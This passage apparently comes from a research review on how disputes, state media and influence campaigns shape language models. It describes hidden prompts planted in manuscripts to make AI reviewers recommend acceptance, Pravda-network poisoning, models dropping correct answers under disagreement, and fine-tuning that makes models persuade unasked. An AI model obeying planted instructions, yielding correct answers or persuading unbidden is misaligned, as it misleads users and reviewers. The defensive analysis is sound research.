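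They then gave Llama 2, an older open model, additional training on such news. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers to political questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time. Commercial models showed a similar pattern. Nine people compared their answers to the same questions in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and rated the Chinese answer as more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models answering in a country's own language were more favourable to its government where the press was less free. This is a correlation, and other differences between the languages could contribute to it, but the training experiment makes the explanation plausible. The team later repeated the audits on newer models and got much the same results.

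Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, told Princeton's public policy school (Princeton SPIA, 2026) that states' efforts to control the media can influence models unintentionally. A government that publishes its own version of events for its citizens also spreads that version across the web. The risk is greatest in languages with little other text. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) estimates that state media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data in Uyghur.

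Language also affects which sources chatbots cite. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) detected no preference for state-controlled media in answers to English questions. When questions were in a country's own language, chatbots cited that country's state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic.

Studies of deliberate campaigns to influence chatbots disagree more. Much of the argument concerns the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Kremlin claims. In March 2025 the company NewsGuard reported that chatbots often repeated the network's false claims. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's Misinformation Review, criticises that report for using obscure questions and for counting answers that mentioned a claim but flagged it as false. The audit covered four chatbots in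 April 2025.

Three larger or newer tests followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos examined claims from a Russian organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026). GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026) describes an automated test of five models, with questions drawn from both propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine.

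| Test | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | | 33% repeated false claims |
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | 5% supported false claims and 8% cited Pravda sites |
| Demos | 3,000 | About one in six supported or amplified the claims, and 52% rebutted them |
| GDI | 256 | About 70% repeated false or contested claims |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

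The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. GDI looked for gaps in news coverage, while Greene and Shapiro found that the rate fell even further on ordinary questions about Ukraine. Their test is the best guide to what most users will see, and it suggests that these campaigns have had little success so far. GDI's result suggests that they may work better on obscure topics.

These audits don't establish whether a claim came from a model's training or from a web search it ran before answering. The Misinformation Review audit favours the second explanation, because 34 answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all in response to narrow questions that few reliable sources covered. It calls such gaps in coverage data voids. Little-read talk pages may have a similar weakness, since a manufactured position there may go unopposed.

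The audit also contains an example of the mistake that a model trained to report disputes might make. Of the answers that cited a Pravda site without endorsing its claim, about a third presented the claim as one of several "conflicting reports". This is false balance, because one of the sides was a fabricated story.

### Hidden instructions and AI-written reviews

Some authors have tried to manipulate peer review by hiding instructions in their papers, hoping that a reviewer will give the paper to a language model, which will follow the instructions and recommend acceptance. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 such manuscripts in July 2025. Some of the instructions only asked for a positive review, while others set out a detailed way to evaluate the paper. The study rejects the possible defence that the instructions are a trap for reviewers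 who break the rules by using AI, because they consistently favoured the authors and a trap would work just as well without asking for praise.

The practice has continued. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) reports that a publisher retracted a biomechanics paper after a hidden instruction turned up in it. The researcher Nick Brown also found one in a figure in a preprint, asking for a "balanced but ultimately good review", but the text was missing from the journal's version. A developer who pairs reviews with the published paper could miss the instruction that had influenced them, which is another reason to use the version the reviewers saw.

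Conference organisers also hide instructions, to catch reviewers who use AI without permission. At ICML 2026, a large machine-learning conference, a team led by Nihar Shah put hidden text in every submission, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) announced in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML had rejected 497 papers because the 398 reviewers who submitted them had broken its rules on AI. A program that searched the reviewers' copies for hidden instructions would flag every paper, even when its authors had done nothing wrong.

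Many reviewers use AI undetected. Earlier estimates suggest that language models substantially influenced 6.5% to 16.9% of reviews at four AI conferences. ICML 2026 allowed some reviewers limited AI assistance and banned it entirely for others. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports that, in an anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under the full ban admitted using AI anyway. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered the survey, so the true figure could be quite different.

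The organisers had assigned the two policies at random to a subset of papers and reviewers. The choice of policy had almost no effect on ratings, reviewers' confidence or final decisions, though reviews under the looser policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. Some reviewers under the ban used AI and some under the looser policy presumably did not, so this doesn't show that AI-written reviews are the same as human ones.

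An AI-written review can be a bad record of who disagreed, even if it is better than a human review. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) found that AI reviews beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure the researchers could construct. But if three reviewers paste in the output of the same model, a developer will count three opinions when there may have been only one, and perhaps none of the reviewers holds it. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, warn more generally that models trained on review archives inherit the archives' inconsistent standards and careless reviews.

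Labels on AI-written reviews would help. The AAAI-26 conference added one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers it sent for full review, and a developer can easily exclude these reviews. ICLR requires reviewers to disclose their use of AI, but the ICML survey suggests that many reviewers break such rules.

### Defences and their costs

Deleting every suspicious contribution would also delete some real minority views. A developer can often keep the argument and correct only the number of people behind it. Suppose twelve accounts support a change to a Wikipedia article and five oppose it, and Wikipedia's investigators find that one person runs eight of the twelve. The split is then five people to five. The argument those eight accounts made may still be good, so the developer can record it once, under one person.

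Each type of record needs somewhat different checks.

| Record | Main weaknesses | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia talk pages | Linked accounts, organised editing, invented sources | Wait before copying the page, examine account histories, group linked accounts, follow the citations |
| Peer reviews | Hidden instructions, undisclosed AI use | Search the reviewed version for hidden text, set aside labelled AI reviews, group near-identical ones |
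| Court opinions | Misleading claims in the briefs that judges rely on | Trace factual claims to their original source, group briefs from the same backers |
| Standards archives | Many messages from people with the same interest | Group messages that repeat one argument, note affiliations that people state themselves |

A developer could copy a talk page several months after a discussion ends, when editors have had time to remove false content and expose linked accounts. Graf and colleagues propose, but didn't test, a related check that compares copies of a page from different dates and flags new comments as riskier. The delay would leave recent disputes out of the training data. It also favours whoever controls the page, and would have helped little on the Croatian Wikipedia while administrators there were suppressing dissent. Keeping an early copy as well would preserve arguments that the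 winning side later deleted.

*Account history.* Ignoring new accounts would remove many disposable ones, but a strict rule would remove many other participants too. A minimum of 1,250 edits, for example, would have excluded about half of the participants in the requests for comment that Zhang's team studied. Newcomers may include people who know the subject well but rarely edit Wikipedia. It would be better to examine new accounts more closely than to exclude them.

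*Grouping linked participants* reduces the benefit of running several accounts, but real communities can look like coordinated campaigns. Members of a small religious group may join a discussion on the same day and make similar points because someone has insulted their faith. If the developer counts them as one person, their view will seem rarer than it is. Similar wording is also weak evidence that accounts are linked, because people who write in a second language may use the same AI tool to draft their own opinions, as one IETF participant does. The developer should therefore require stronger evidence before grouping accounts, such as a published finding that one person controls them.

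Source checks catch invented studies and quotations that the source doesn't contain, but accurate advocacy will pass them. GDI suggests, as a possible solution, also excluding sites linked to hostile states. Checks that require published sources disadvantage people whose experience few outlets report. In a language like Uyghur, where state media supply much of the available text, requiring published sources could also favour the government's account over its critics'. A developer can mark a claim as unsupported without deleting the position it was meant to support.

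A developer can test a suspect group of records by retraining the model without it and comparing the new answers with the original model's. This is practical for fine-tuning on a few hundred examples, but not for pretraining a large model. Brazilek and colleagues similarly left out groups of documents to check MAGIC's estimates of each group's effect. The estimates ranked the effects correctly in all ten runs, but each run had only five groups.

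A removal test identifies influential records, which aren't necessarily dishonest. If only one record in the collection contains a minority's argument, removing it will change the model's answers a lot. Deleting records for being influential would remove the rarest positions first, so a person should read each flagged record before anyone removes it.

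## Keeping the model from taking sides or accepting invented disputes

Even records free of planted text can teach a model bad habits. People write most messages in a dispute to win it, so a model trained on them may learn to argue for a side. In the tenancy case, it might tell a tenant that the dissenters were right. A model that sees hundreds of disagreements may also learn to treat any dispute a user mentions as real, and give up a correct answer. It might withdraw its statement of the court's rule because the tenant says a cousin knows an expert who disagrees.

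### Learning to persuade

In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) tested whether training a model on harmless arguments makes it persuade people without being asked. They took a published collection of arguments for 56 claims on uncontentious topics, removed the arguments written to deceive, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the roughly 1,000 that remained. Each training example had a claim as the user's message and an argument for it as the reply.

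In the test, a simulated user expressed doubt about a claim, and another model judged whether the reply tried to change the user's mind.

| Type of claim | Attempts before training | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Harmless opinions, such as whether fresh juice tastes better | 59% | 72% |
| Undermining control, such as ignoring legal limits on AI | 25% | 33% |
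| Plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping | 0% | 4% |
| Controversial questions, such as abortion | 78% | 77% |

The example replies are more worrying for this purpose than the percentages. The original model usually acknowledged several perspectives, while the trained one often picked a side. When a user said that bottled juice tasted fine, the original model replied that it depends on taste, and the trained model insisted on fresh juice.

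The simulated user always doubted the claim, so the model would have scored the same whether it had learned to promote conspiracy theories or just to contradict people. The judge also seems to have had a low threshold, since it found persuasion in 78% of the original model's replies on controversial questions. Chang and colleagues tested one model and one set of arguments, and no human checked the judge's decisions.

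Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, measured the effect on people. They trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B first on conspiracy websites, then on arguments from the same published collection, and finally on pairs of arguments in which one had changed readers' minds more than the other. They then tested how far the model's texts from each stage moved the opinions of 835 Americans on ten political issues. The average shift was 0.10 after the conspiracy stage, 0.18 after the arguments and 0.19 after the pairs, compared with 0.06 for a neutral text.

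The second stage therefore made a modest difference of 0.30 standard deviations, and the third made almost none. This suggests that training a model to imitate arguments can make it more persuasive even without preference training. But the researchers had first trained every one of these models on the conspiracy websites, because the original model still refused some instructions to be persuasive, so the study can't show what the arguments would do to an ordinary model. The researchers also didn't preregister the study by publishing their analysis plan in advance.

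### Persuasion and accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern in a much larger project, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 76,977 British adults talk to models that tried to persuade them about political issues. They measured how much people's agreement changed on a 100-point scale, and used another model to check the accuracy of 466,769 claims. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the claims similarly.

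Here, fine-tuning on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations did not significantly increase persuasion, and the share of accurate claims rose by 4.9 percentage points. Using a reward model to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies increased the shift in opinion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points.

Instructions had a larger effect on accuracy. When the researchers told models to use facts and evidence, the average shift rose from 8.3 to 10.6 points. But only 62% of the claims made by GPT-4o's March 2025 version were accurate under this instruction, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods probably didn't persuade people. Telling a Llama model to invent information didn't make it more persuasive, while conversations with more claims were generally more persuasive. Making more claims seems to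 make a model more persuasive, with more errors as a side effect.

The two studies differ on whether imitation increases persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained on conversations in which models had already been told to persuade, so there may have been little left to learn. Dalmiere and colleagues trained on written arguments, going through them ten times.

None of the three teams trained on deliberation records. A talk page contains replies from both sides, so a model trained on it might learn to argue for either one, or it might learn that arguments have counterarguments. The most obvious danger is keeping only the arguments that succeeded. For example, a developer who kept only the author replies that raised a reviewer's rating would be selecting for persuasion, much as the reward model did.

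### Giving up correct answers

Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, tested what models do when someone disagrees with them. They used 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law, each with a passage of evidence meant to settle it. After a model answered, they asked it to reconsider. In one version they mentioned no other opinion, in another they told the model that another assistant had given the opposite answer, and in a third they added that this assistant specialised in the field. The other assistant gave no reasons.

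The table shows the results for the specialist version. The last four models are newer and answered only 250 questions, with somewhat different prompts.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 76.0% | 16.9% | 28.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 69.2% | 23.3% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 89.7% | 82.9% | 10.2% | 22.6% |
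| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 80.7% | 15.5% | 62.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.7% | 85.8% | 11.4% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 89.2% | 80.4% | 12.6% | 22.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | 90.0% | 85.2% | 7.1% | 16.0% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 89.8% | 87.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 89.6% | 1.4% | 14.8% |

Every model changed its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, yet all but one lost accuracy. This is because they had many more right answers to lose. If a share $a$ of the first answers is right, and the model changes a share $h$ of its right answers and $b$ of its wrong ones, its accuracy changes by

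$$(1-a)\,b-a\,h.$$

Reconsidering therefore helps only if $b/h$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that starts at 90% accuracy must be more than nine times as likely to change a wrong answer as to change a right one. GPT-4o-mini needed a ratio of about 6.7, but its actual ratio was 1.7.

Among the five older models, average accuracy fell from 87.3% to 79.3% in medicine, from 86.0% to 82.8% in science and from 85.9% to 77.0% in law. Among the newer models, accuracy fell least in medicine rather than science, so the order of the fields may not be meaningful.

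Calling the other assistant "specialised" affected some models more than others. GPT-4o-mini abandoned 10.0% of its right answers when the other assistant was anonymous and 16.9% when it was a specialist. For Claude Sonnet 4 the figures were 22.0% and 23.3%, so disagreement had nearly the same effect with or without the label.

But deferring to a specialist is often sensible. Suppose a model is right 87% of the time and a specialist 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the specialist is right about 74% of the time. In this experiment, the "specialist" always contradicted the model, so the specialist was wrong on more than four questions in five. The models could not have inferred this, but they still had the same evidence. Tang and Lin also did not tell the models that experts disagree among themselves, the claim a model trained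 on disputes would be most likely to defer to.

Arguments can make the problem worse. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, gave six mostly small models up to four rounds of false arguments. By the end, the models had switched from a right answer to a wrong one on an average of 82% of medical questions and about 57% of general-knowledge questions. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer weakened their resistance more often than it strengthened it.

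Models don't always back down when a user expresses doubt. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, asked three small open models about climate change, vaccines and evolution while varying how sceptical the user sounded. None of them moved toward false balance in a single reply. Llama-3.1-8B even used nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus on climate change. But its rebuttals of vaccine myths weakened slightly, and over five increasingly sceptical messages it became less firm about some basic climate facts. Mistral-7B hardly reacted to a single sceptical message, apparently because it barely detected the user's doubt, so its steadiness may not carry over to other situations.

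### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

Some evidence also suggests that chatbots influence people in a fairly benign way. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of people answer questions about policy, read balanced briefing material, discuss it in small groups, question experts who disagree, and then answer again. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, compared opinion changes in four American deliberative polls with those produced by talking to a chatbot.

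Their preregistered experiment had 4,088 American participants and 65 policy proposals. Three quarters of the participants discussed one group of proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and the rest talked to a model about travel. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. Where deliberation had increased support for a proposal, the chatbots tended to increase it too. This association was statistically significant both for questions about American politics and for those about how chatbots should behave. Talking about travel had no such effect, so merely using a chatbot does not explain the result. The six models had very similar effects.

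This is somewhat reassuring about ordinary models, but it doesn't show that their influence is good. The comparison uses average changes across many people, and a chatbot could move the average in the same direction while giving worse reasons. The polls took place between 2019 and 2023, so the models' training data may also include reports of the results. More than half of the proposals listed in the supplement to *DeliberationBench* concern chatbots themselves, and a chatbot isn't a neutral source on that subject.

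Other effects of the conversations did not match the polls. Deliberation in the polls had brought people's opinions closer together. Opinions spread out slightly after the chatbot conversations, though not significantly more than in the travel group. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had shrunk by 0.31 points on a ten-point scale in the polls but did not shrink with the chatbots. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

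The deliberative poll is itself open to question as a standard. Someone has to choose its briefing material, and a chatbot with newer evidence might rightly move people in the opposite direction from the poll. Hewitt and colleagues say that developers should not train models to match the polls.

A change in a user's opinion also doesn't show whether the model reported a dispute fairly. A user may learn something from a fair account of the minimum wage debate and change their mind, or read a slanted account and keep the same opinion. A developer who wants to know whether the model takes sides therefore has to examine its answers.

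### Training on reports and settled questions

The simplest protection against the model taking sides is to train it to write reports about disputes rather than the messages in them. The developer can put the full thread or court opinion in the prompt and calculate the loss only on the report that follows. The model then reads Castellano's claim that a text message is not written notice, but learns to write "Castellano argued that a text message is not written notice".

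The best support for this is that PaLM 2 became more neutral even on new topics after Hoffmann's team fine-tuned it on neutral answers. Chang's result is a reason to avoid the alternative. Nobody appears to have compared the two directly, but it would be easy to do so by training one copy of a model on the messages and another on reports about the same threads.

A developer who does want to train on the messages could label them as advocacy. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related technique in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait. Because the prompt already accounts for the trait, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it in general. A developer might write "Argue for one side of this dispute" above each message. The trait can still return when something in a later prompt triggers it. That would be fine if a user had asked for the tenant's best case,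 but not if the user merely sounded angry with a landlord. The experiments covered only fine-tuning, and suppressing one trait sometimes affected another.

Adding questions with settled answers to the training data, like the controls in the test set, can protect against the model accepting invented disputes. Some of these examples should include a user who claims a dispute that doesn't exist, such as that scientists are divided over whether vaccines cause autism. But a model trained only to resist such claims could also reject good arguments. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had two small models debate trivia questions and used the debates to train other models, including Llama-3.1-70B. They then measured how often Llama-3.1-70B adopted a false answer after being given arguments for that answer.

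| Training of Llama-3.1-70B | False answers adopted |
|---|---|
| None | 60.8% |
| Only to accept persuasion | 85.8% |
| Only to resist persuasion | 15.1% |
| Both, in equal amounts | 22.7% |

Training only to resist did badly on another test, in which half of the challenges were correct, although it looks best here. Mixed training did best on that test, with an average accuracy of 63.9% across three models, up from 48.9% without it. The controls should include users who are right to object. The model should keep its answer if a tenant says that an expert disagrees with the court, but if the tenant cites a law passed last month that bans notice by text, the model should check the law and change its answer if the citation is correct.

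Such training may not work on every model. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned models to resist false arguments, GPT-4o-mini's resistance rose from 60.1% to 98.6%, but Llama 3.3-70B's rose only from 13.1% to 13.7%. The researchers did not test whether the trained models would still accept a valid correction.

Instructions can also help. When Tang and Lin told three models to change an answer only if the evidence supported the change, the models abandoned 76 right answers, down from 171. The instruction worked less well when the other assistant gave an argument. All of these studies used questions with one correct answer, so they support including settled questions as controls but don't show how a model should respond when a user challenges its account of a live disagreement.

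### Swapping the sides

A developer can check for both failures by asking each question twice with the sides reversed. In one version the user sounds like a landlord, and in the other like a tenant. Suppose a grader rates how far each answer favours landlords, from −2 to 2. If the scores are $x$ for the landlord and $y$ for the tenant, then

$$\text{lean}=\frac{x+y}{2},\qquad \text{pull}=\frac{x-y}{2}.$$

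The lean is the model's preference regardless of who asks, and the pull is how far it moves toward the user's view. Scores of 1.5 and −0.5 give a lean of 0.5 and a pull of 1, so the user's view affects this model's answers more than its own lean does. A model that contradicts its users would have a negative pull. This test could have shown whether Chang's model had learned to promote conspiracy theories or to argue with its users.

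The pull should be close to zero on every question. The lean should be close to zero when the dispute is about values, but not when the question is settled or the evidence clearly favours one side.

*Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that giving a model arguments for only one side of a controversial question moved its answer toward that side. If a test supplies arguments for only one side, such as the landlord's, developers should also run a matching test with only the tenant's.

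The order of the positions can also matter. When Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had a strong and a weak model discuss trivia questions, accuracy was 8.7 percentage points lower if the model that was wrong went first. Mixed training largely removed this difference. For a deliberation record, the developer can present the dissent before the majority opinion in half of the tests and check that the model reports the same law and credits each argument to the right judge.
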